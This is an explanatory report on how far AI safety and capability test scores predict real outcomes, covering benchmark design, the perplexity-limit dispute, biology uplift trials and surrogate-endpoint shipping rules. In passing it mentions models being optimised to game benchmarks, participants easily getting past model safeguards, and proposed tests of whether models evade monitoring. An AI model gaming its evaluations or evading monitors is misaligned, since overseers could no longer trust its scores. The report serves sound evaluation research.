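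Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79 percent) have a pass or fail rate as their main or only result, so an insult and a usable set of weapon instructions can count as one failure each. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those have a principled basis for the grades, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on the designers' judgment or on labels from a language model, or give no reason for their grades.

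Most benchmarks also come without a confidence interval. A model that fails none of 300 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 1 percent. That figure assumes the prompts are a random sample of what people ask, which they almost never are.

These counts give a little-used academic benchmark the same weight as one that a company relies on before every release. They show what researchers have built but not how much any decision depends on the weaker tests.

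### How equal scores can hide a tenfold difference in risk

Yu and colleagues recommend combining a benchmark's failure rates with estimates of how often each kind of request occurs in real use. When they did so, systems with similar scores differed about tenfold in implied risk. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of prompts about a common misuse, such as writing scam messages, and a rare one, such as planning an attack on a power grid. In a million real conversations, 1,000 people ask for the common kind of help and ten ask for the rare kind. Failures on either kind affect the score equally, although the common requests occur 100 times as often.

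| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the common misuse | 10% | 1% |
| Failure rate on the rare misuse | 1% | 10% |
| **Failure rate on the benchmark** | **5.5%** | **5.5%** |
| Common failures per million conversations | 100 | 10 |
| Rare failures per million conversations | 0.1 | 1 |
| **All failures per million conversations** | **100.1** | **11** |

The two models have identical benchmark scores, but model A gives harmful help about nine times as often. Model B can still do more harm overall if its failures are more severe. If one rare failure does as much damage as 1,000 common ones, model A does 200 units of harm per million conversations and model B does 1,010.

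Yu and colleagues used a similar calculation to estimate financial losses, and found that under typical assumptions about severity, a medium-sized platform would lose on the order of $10,000 a year. An estimate like this is more useful to a company than a pass rate when failures are frequent and mild. It is much less useful for biological weapons, because almost all the expected harm comes from an event that may never have happened, and nobody has a sample from which to estimate its frequency or severity.

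### Task assumptions and outcome assumptions

Better tests would close some of the gaps between a score and real life, but others would remain however good the test was. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds by the data needed to check each assumption.

A task assumption is that the benchmark's conversations resemble real ones. A medical benchmark may consist of questions that doctors wrote, each with all the relevant facts in a single message, whereas patients leave things out and answer follow-up questions. Researchers can check the assumption by comparing the benchmark's prompts and responses with those in real use, and can rewrite the benchmark if they differ.

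An outcome assumption concerns what happens after the conversation, such as that patients will follow correct advice, or that health workers who like a model's suggestions will make better decisions with them. Researchers cannot settle either assumption from transcripts, so they need experiments with people or records of what happened to the patients.

Raman and colleagues write the gap between performance in use, R_D, and performance on the benchmark, R_B, as a sum of contributions Γ, one for each assumption a that fails:

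R_D − R_B = Σ Γₐ

In a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, people used language models to work out what was wrong with a patient.

| Conditions | Correct diagnoses | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the questions, one message each | 95% | |
| Patients write the questions, one message each | 83% | −12 points |
| Patients write the questions, several messages | 64% | −19 points |
| Participants use the model and decide for themselves | 34% | −30 points |

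On these figures, a more realistic benchmark would have revealed 31 of the 61 points lost, and only an experiment with people could have revealed the other 30. The split is approximate because Raman and colleagues calculated the 30 points by subtraction, so they include any difference between the conversations that the earlier steps missed. Raman and colleagues don't expect the proportions to hold elsewhere.

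The distinction between task and outcome assumptions also applies to misuse. The assumption that a model that passes an exam can also carry out a task alone is largely a task assumption, and developers can test it by giving the model the task. The assumption that a novice gains from the model's help is an outcome assumption. A company can study it with volunteers, but must still assume that the results apply to attackers. For refusals, a company can compare its test prompts with the harmful requests it receives, but it usually can't find out what people did after the model refused.

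### Which decisions depend on the scores

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that set out what the company will do if a model becomes dangerous enough. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers specify capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, then test for them and use the results in decisions about development and release.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked this way. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but it released the model with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule that out.

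OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, had two capability levels. A model with "High" capability in an area such as biology needed adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needed them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "Critical Capability Levels", with early warning tests meant to prompt action before a model reached one.

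Two sets of proxies therefore inform the same release decision. A capability test helps determine whether a model needs safeguards, and refusal rates and attempted jailbreaks help determine whether the safeguards work. A misleading capability result does more damage, because a company that wrongly considers a model harmless has less reason to examine its safeguards closely.

Anthropic also watches for signs that AI is speeding up AI research itself. For this it uses an index that combines many benchmarks, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains. The method comes from the theory behind standardised exams. In its simplest form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

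1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. Fitting the formula to many models and benchmarks together puts them all on one scale, even if no model has taken every test.

The index is more reliable than any single benchmark, but it has the same weaknesses. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the original version, requires at least four benchmark results for each model. It warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make their models look more capable than they are.

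### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 AI companies began arguing in public about whether to use a quite different number to decide how fast to advance. The background was partly alarm that AI research was speeding itself up. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October, with a plausible range from 30 percent faster to three times as fast.

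On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. This stage is pretraining. The model's log-perplexity, or loss, on a new text of N tokens is

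−(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower figure means better prediction. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the right token a typical probability of 37 percent. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to 50 percent.

Pachocki's main reason for tracking progress in this one process is that it produces the intelligence that the many methods for building an AI model mostly harness. He published OpenAI's own figures in support. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). The measurements cover 13 models and use a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration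 in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast.

Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out one advantage of perplexity, which is that it has stayed informative while models outgrew many benchmarks. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers a perplexity limit to one on computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

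Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures. His main objection is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

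| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". He also expects companies to respond to a limit, possibly by pretraining smaller models and relying more on reinforcement learning, which may be harder to do safely.

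Perplexity fails the requirement of full capture that Prentice set for drugs, because models with the same loss differ widely in capability depending on how their developers trained them after pretraining. Kaplan's measure is a set of benchmarks, so some of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 could reflect training suited to those benchmarks. But o3 was clearly better at mathematics and programming, and Pachocki had listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his proposal.

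Researchers still disagree about how far later training can improve capability without better pretraining, and nobody has shown who is right. If the gains from later training soon run out, a limit on pretraining loss would eventually limit capability too. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

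Larsen and colleagues add two objections of their own:

- **Gaming:** A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to words that occur in real text. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.
- **Stored-up progress:** Companies would go on discovering better training methods while the limit kept them from using them. If someone then broke the agreement or stole the methods, capabilities could jump.

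They still favour the proposal, though less than some alternatives, because an incomplete limit can slow progress and companies can add to it later. They also think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set. Each company currently measures loss on its own data in its own units, so the heights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves can't be meaningfully compared.

A shared test set would not settle where to put the limit. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. But Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. No data connect a loss of 0.70 or a capability score of 150 to an amount of harm, whereas many trials that counted strokes support the use of blood pressure.

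According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before anyone else can test it.

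## How well do AI test scores predict results in real use?

In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties. That summer Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI could help beginners do such work at a laboratory bench. Beginners who could use AI did no better on the main measure than beginners who had only the internet, although the trial was too small to rule out that AI had doubled their success rate. Researchers have found similar gaps between scores and results in medicine and office work, but some tests make AI look less useful than it is.

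### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in full in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so most already knew some science, though they were new to laboratory work. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with a goal for each task but no instructions.

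The investigators randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety filters. The other 76 participants had the internet with AI blocked.

The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists judging the results did not know which group a sample came from. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

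| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The bottom row comes from four people with AI and five without it. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order.

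AI seemed to help people get started. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the investigators tracked, and its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 63 percent of the others, a gap that chance would produce about one time in forty. But the investigators compared several tasks in more than one way, so this result is only suggestive.

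### What the trial could not rule out

Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial had little power to detect a difference. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

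The trial was far too small by the sample-size formula used earlier for strokes. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, a trial needs about 425 people per group for a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and about 2,200 per group for the same chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold (range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85 percent probability that AI helps at all. This is the best single estimate from the trial, but they chose the analysis after they knew the task results were sparse, so it deserves less trust than a planned one.

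The importance of even a doubling depends on how many people attempt an attack. In the trial, four of the 77 beginners using mid-2025 models succeeded, so the true success rate for such beginners in these conditions was very unlikely to be above about 13 percent.

### What forecasters expected

Most specialists had expected more uplift. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology.

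| Median forecast of success at all three core tasks | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate. They overestimated beginners in general even more than they overestimated AI. But the survey included only 17 virologists, so their larger errors could be partly due to chance.

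Forecasters in the survey also estimated the risk of harm itself, which no trial of this kind can measure. They gave the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they learned the trial's result. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

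Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without it. Their median estimate of the risk of a disaster in that case was 0.7 percent, so they associated a fivefold effect in the laboratory with roughly double the risk. This is the closest anyone has come to estimating how harm changes with the results of an uplift study, and it is based entirely on judgment.

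### The same generation of models on screen

A second study from 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), gave beginners much the same models but had them work only at a computer. It used eight sets of difficult biology problems, many from the benchmarks companies use to score their models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

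This time AI made a large difference. It raised beginners' average accuracy from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times. The study's headline figure is that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of success rates.

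| Average score | Beginners without AI | Beginners with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given here | 25% | 33% |

Complete beginners who used AI scored higher than experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, but in a laboratory study, models of the same generation did not clearly help people finish the work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Working scientists seem to have had a similar experience. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help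 from it in the lab.

The results of the two uplift studies are less directly comparable than they look. The on-screen study had only ten participants, none with a science background, who answered written questions alternately with and without AI. The laboratory trial used different people, half of them from biological subjects. The on-screen study also mostly measured whether AI helps people pass exams that AI can already pass. On several benchmarks, the best model working alone beat the beginners who were using it. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, for example, the model alone scored 49 percent. Even on written questions, the beginners failed to use much of the models' knowledge.

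One exception was a task in which the investigators gave participants a published paper containing the key method. Those with AI scored 53 percent and those without it scored 58 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI had mainly helped participants find the right literature, which was unnecessary once they had the paper. The result is uncertain because the investigators accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help with the task.

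### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Many people take the laboratory result as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that comes only from practice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource, which fits that interpretation because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause when they went back to the conversations and laboratory notebooks. The first step in assembling the DNA was to choose the right pieces from a list, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly because their orders included the right pieces, but many had also ordered wrong pieces and used them. According to the notebooks, only 29 people had both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt.

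Only 29 of the 56 people had any chance of success, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded. The other 27 would have failed regardless of their hands-on skill, and the models had often given wrong advice at the point where these people lost their chance. Counting all 56 people gives a success rate of 21 percent, which can make hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

How much newer models help beginners depends on why beginners fail. If they lack hands-on practice, a more knowledgeable model may add little. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models should help more, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. These models also handle badly written questions better. But a model that picks the right pieces when researchers ask may still not help a beginner succeed. The reanalysis makes it more likely that newer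 models have a larger effect on beginners' success, but it did not measure that effect.

### Are there trials with newer models?

Luca Righetti, a senior author on Active Site's trial, noted in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while participants were still in the laboratory. By December 2026 the models in the trial were well over a year old. Active Site intends to repeat the study, but no finished repeat with newer models has appeared.

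The closest recent evidence is much weaker. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which beginners wrote a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing model. Assessors marked the plans against 14 requirements, but nobody tried them out. Reflection concluded that neither model gives beginners material help. The company itself describes the study as small, with one significant outlier, so it cannot establish that conclusion. At most, it failed to find a difference. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

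After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that if the study were repeated in 2026, 7 percent of the AI group would succeed, rising to 11 percent by 2030. These forecasts are cautious. The forecasters had greatly overestimated the success rate the first time, and they made the new forecasts before anyone had shown how much of the failure came from advice that later models get right.

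### Medicine, programming and research work

Correct diagnoses also fell in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, from 95 percent when the models worked alone to 34 percent when members of the public used them. But these figures don't show whether people did better with a model than without one.

The best-known surprise came from a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, in which experienced developers took about 20 percent longer to finish tasks in open-source projects when they could use AI tools. The developers and outside experts had both expected AI to save time. People still quote the result, but hardly anyone now uses the tools in the trial.

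METR began a larger trial that August, but more and more developers refused to take part because they would have to do some of their tasks without AI. The following February, METR (2026) called the new data unreliable. Developers who gain the most from AI are presumably the least willing to work without it, so their absence makes the measured benefit too small. METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it had only very weak evidence of how much. The makers of Makena had the same problem recruiting American women, who would not risk being given a placebo.

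Trials can keep their volunteers by giving everyone AI and randomising which model they get. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But such a trial measures only how much better one model is than another on one task, not how much AI helps compared with no AI.

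Epoch AI, whose capability index Anthropic adapted, has compared that index with its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch does regularly and marked the results against the standard it expects of employees. None of the models met that standard, including the top two on the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average of 65 percent for the leaders at that time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

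The tasks all come from one research organisation, and the same models might do better or worse on another employer's work. A mark out of a hundred for a report is also only a proxy for whether the report is useful, though it is much closer to that outcome than a benchmark score is.

### Why some scores are too high and others too low

When a test omits a hard part of the job, its scores overstate what a model will achieve in real use. Hong, Burnham and Bye list some reasons why this is common. Researchers prefer tasks that are easy to mark, and they often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than what people can do. Developers sometimes train their models for the test. In biology, another reason is that experts write the questions. A beginner may not know the technical terms that draw out a good answer, and may not notice a bad one.

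A score can also understate what people will do with a model, because a benchmark usually gives the model one attempt, while a real user can keep prompting it for hours. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the beginners in Zhang and colleagues' study averaged 28 percent with AI, while the best model alone scored 21 percent. Some participants had found the questions posted online, which may have inflated the beginners' average. Safety tests can understate risk for the same reason. Almost 90 percent of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

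Trials with people also have errors, and Righetti acknowledges in a post for METR that nobody yet knows whether these make real effects look too large or too small. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have got them better advice. Others may later build tools that make the same model much easier to use. Both points suggest that the trial underestimated how much AI could help a determined person. But participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, so extra use alone may not help much. The investigators also supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, so the success rates are too high as a guide to real attacks, but this has no obvious effect on the ratio between the groups.

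So there is no standard discount a company can apply to its scores. It has to find out how a particular score relates to a particular result. It can do this for ordinary products because it makes many changes and can measure what users do after each one.

### Deciding when a score is enough

Mårten Schultzberg of Spotify applies the statistics of surrogate endpoints to this problem in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026). Schultzberg considers a company that constantly adjusts a product built on a language model. The company can run a quick offline test of each change, such as a new prompt or a different model. It can also run an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some live users get the new version and others the old one. A/B tests are slow, so the company would like to skip them when the offline result is clear.

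Companies usually check an offline test by asking whether its scores agree with human scores, or whether it ranks models in the order people would. Neither check shows whether product changes that raise the test score tend to improve outcomes for users, which is what the company needs to know. That relationship is called trial-level surrogacy, with each product change corresponding to one drug trial.

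Schultzberg's rule has three outcomes. Let x be the measured change in the test score and τ the unknown effect on users. The company picks an acceptable risk of error α, say 10 percent, and then

- ships the change without an A/B test if P(τ ≤ 0 | x) ≤ α,
- stops it if P(τ > 0 | x) ≤ α,
- runs an A/B test in every other case.

To calculate these probabilities, it needs records of past changes for which it has both a test result and an A/B result. If the effects follow a bell curve, then for a given x the best prediction of τ and the variance around it are

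m = μ_Y + (Ω_SY ÷ A)(x − μ_S)

v = Ω_YY − Ω_SY² ÷ A

Here μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects of past changes on the score and on users, Ω_YY is the variance of the effects on users, and Ω_SY is the covariance of the two. A is the variance of the effects on the score plus the error variance of the new test. A noisier test makes A larger, which makes the prediction depend less on the score and makes it more uncertain.

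His running example is a customer-support agent. The test score is the share of sample replies that a judge marks correct, and the result that matters is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a human stepping in or the customer coming back within a week. He assumes R²(trial) is 0.6. With his other figures, the rule works out as follows.

| Change in test score | Predicted change in problems solved | Chance of no benefit or harm | Decision at α = 10% |
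|---|---|---|---|
| +3 points | +0.28 points | 9.6% | Ship |
| +1 point | +0.10 points | 33% | A/B test |
| −1 point | −0.09 points | 66% | A/B test |
| −4 points | −0.37 points | 96% | Stop |

The exact boundaries are +2.94 and −3.02 points. The upper one is a version of Burzykowski and Buyse's surrogate threshold effect. About 14 percent of changes are above the upper boundary and 6 percent are below the lower one. The remaining 80 percent still need an experiment, even though the test has a fairly strong link to the outcome. With α at 5 percent, the shipping boundary is 2.35 points if R² is 0.9 and 6.28 points if it is 0.3, which few changes would reach.

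The company's test results and A/B results both contain random error, which can make a good test look weak. In the support example, it would make a true R² of 0.6 look like 0.24. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known error variances before calculating the correlation. The correction works well on average in his simulations, but it can fail for individual companies. With 100 past changes and a rule meant to limit risk to 5 percent, the actual risk exceeded that limit for a fifth of the simulated companies. With 400 past changes, it did so for 6 percent.

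He says his strongest assumption is that the next change resembles the past ones. Mixing different kinds of change can produce a misleading correlation. In an example he constructs, the score has no predictive value within either of two groups of changes, but combining the groups gives an R² of 0.81 because one group has larger effects on both measures. Anyone who compares AI models across several years risks the same mistake. Newer models score higher on benchmarks and are also more useful, so scores and usefulness will correlate across generations even if a benchmark is worthless for choosing between two models released in the same month.

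### How a slightly biased judge reverses a result

Companies often use a language model as the judge because people are too slow to mark thousands of replies. Mistakes are tolerable if the judge makes them equally often for the old and new versions, because they then shrink the measured gain without reversing it. Even a slight bias toward one version is much worse because it can reverse the result.

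Suppose 63 percent of the old version's replies are good, and 65 percent of the new version's. The judge wrongly passes 5 percent of bad replies from either version. It passes 90 percent of the old version's good replies but only 87 percent of the new version's, perhaps because it penalizes their style.

| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that are good | 63% | 65% | **+2.0 points** |
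| Replies passed by an even-handed judge | 58.55% | 60.25% | **+1.7 points** |
| Replies passed by the harsher judge | 58.55% | 58.30% | **−0.25 points** |

A bias of three points has turned a real improvement into an apparent loss. Testing more replies doesn't help, since that only makes the estimate of the biased score more precise. Bias can also create a false gain. Language models are known to favour their own writing, so a company that switches its product to the model it also uses as a judge may see its score rise without any improvement that customers would notice. To detect this, people have to mark a sample of replies from both versions, because a sample from the old version alone would miss it.

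### What 183 headline experiments showed

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen visitors. He kept 183 experiments after removing those where the randomisation had failed or too few people had seen the headlines. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The outcome was the share of visitors who clicked.

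After the correction for noise, R² was 0.023, so changes in clarity explained about 2 percent of the variation in changes in clicks. Under the rule, a headline could ship without an A/B test only if its clarity rose by 134 points. The scale ends at 100, so the rule sent every headline to a test.

This example clearly shows that the rule can be used to identify a useless score, because the measurements were precise enough that noise can't explain the weak link. It doesn't show that AI tests in general predict badly. The judge rated clarity, and a headline can attract clicks by being vague, so a test of how tempting each headline was might have predicted clicks much better. The changes were also to headlines, not to an AI system.

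### Why relying on the score hides its failures

A company that starts using the rule will gradually lose the ability to check it. Before, it ran A/B tests on all kinds of changes and could see whether large gains in the score went with better results for users. Afterwards, it tests only changes with middling scores, so it no longer measures the effects of those that score well enough to ship at once.

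Suppose the developers unintentionally learn to make the support agent write replies that the judge scores highly. Changes that raise the score a lot no longer help solve customers' problems, while changes that raise it a little work as before. The A/B tests the company still runs all look normal because it no longer tests the changes that fail.

Schultzberg's remedy is to run A/B tests anyway on a random share of the changes that the rule would ship. He calls these audit experiments, and a company can also run them on changes that the rule would have stopped. The changes have to be chosen at random because if managers audited only the ones that worried them, the results would not represent the rest.

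Suppose a company considers 1,000 changes a year and ships 140 of them under the rule for the support agent. Normally one in twenty of the shipped changes does harm. If the company audits 20 of the 140 at random, it expects to find one harmful change, and will find three or more only about 8 percent of the time. If the link between test scores and real results has weakened so much that three in ten shipped changes do harm, it will find three or more about 96 percent of the time. Three harmful changes among 20 audits is therefore a sensible threshold for an alarm. This assumes that every audit gives a clear answer, and small effects would need larger experiments. The audits also mean that 20 changes reach customers later than they could have.

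## Which parts of the comparison with drugs carry over to AI?

A company that sells a customer-support agent can compare its test scores with what customers did next. Nobody can check a test of weapons-related skills that way, so anyone who distrusts such a test has to argue from experience elsewhere. The argument from medicine goes like this:

1. AI test scores are surrogates. Companies use them in place of the harm or benefit they care about.
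2. Surrogates that specialists found plausible have misled drug regulators.
3. AI scores have had less validation than those surrogates had.
4. So companies and governments should not base release decisions on scores alone.

### How well the premises hold up

AI researchers accept that their tests, like surrogate endpoints, are proxies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, describes dangerous capability evaluations as measuring performance on "proxy tasks".

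If anything, calling these scores "surrogates" overstates their value as evidence. A drug trial can measure blood pressure and strokes in the same patients, but an AI test measures a model's answers, while any harm happens to people. Schultzberg points out that researchers usually have no shared unit, such as a patient, on which to observe both the answers and the harm, so they can't test for individual-level surrogacy. A benchmark is more like a test of a drug on cells in a dish, which can justify starting human trials but not approving the drug. Uplift studies are closer to a real surrogate, because they measure what people achieve.

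Plausible surrogates for drug benefit can fail, but some have been useful. About 60 percent of accelerated approvals for cancer drugs became traditional approvals, and using viral load as a surrogate brought effective HIV drugs to patients sooner. This record is a good reason to check a surrogate before trusting it, but not to assume that it is wrong.

The third premise is true of some AI scores and false of others. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the real-world outcomes they are meant to represent. Benchmark prompts also may not resemble real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 queries from real users and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Kaur adds that those users were mostly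 ordinary people, so the benchmarks could still resemble what attackers write.

Drug surrogates often rest on less evidence than one might expect. For more than half of the surrogates in the 2024 review of chronic diseases, nobody had published a pooled analysis. A software company with records of 200 A/B tests could know more about how well its score works as a surrogate than researchers learned about amyloid from 23 trials of anti-amyloid drugs. But for weapons, no records link any score to any amount of harm, whereas cardiologists in the 1980s at least knew that patients with more extra heartbeats died more often.

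Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if better evidence is available, or if going without it does more harm than waiting for it. A drug company can run a trial that counts deaths, but an AI company often has no equivalent, so it can accept that it shouldn't rely on scores alone and still not know what else to use.

### Could a regulator approve AI models as the FDA approves drugs?

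Several politicians, researchers and AI executives have proposed an agency that would license advanced models. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined what such an agency would need. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The table gives their main conditions.

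| Condition | Drugs | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A molecule that stays the same | Developers and customers keep changing models through further training and added tools |
| Measurable risks | Known harms, such as liver damage, that are common enough to count | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Observable testing | Companies register a drug before testing it on people, and the regulator sees the results | Developers have largely decided what to test and what to disclose |
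| Enforceable rules | Insurers and doctors make it hard to sell an unapproved drug widely | Suppliers of computing power can detect large training runs, but small or foreign developers may escape |

The first condition also fails because someone could steal an unreleased model and use it, whereas a drug that never reaches the market harms nobody. Approval at release would therefore come too late for some risks, and a regulator might have to control training as well.

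AI testing has become easier to observe since 2024. Anthropic now publishes a system card, a long account of test results, with each model, and regular risk reports covering all its models. It lists a Californian transparency law and a European code of practice among the rules it follows. But it still runs most of the tests itself. Banks face far closer scrutiny. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

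The FDA is an imperfect model. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to for drugs approved in 2008.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the rules and, perhaps most important, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. The second matters more for the argument about surrogates, because even an agency with complete power over releases would have to base its decisions on the same doubtful scores.

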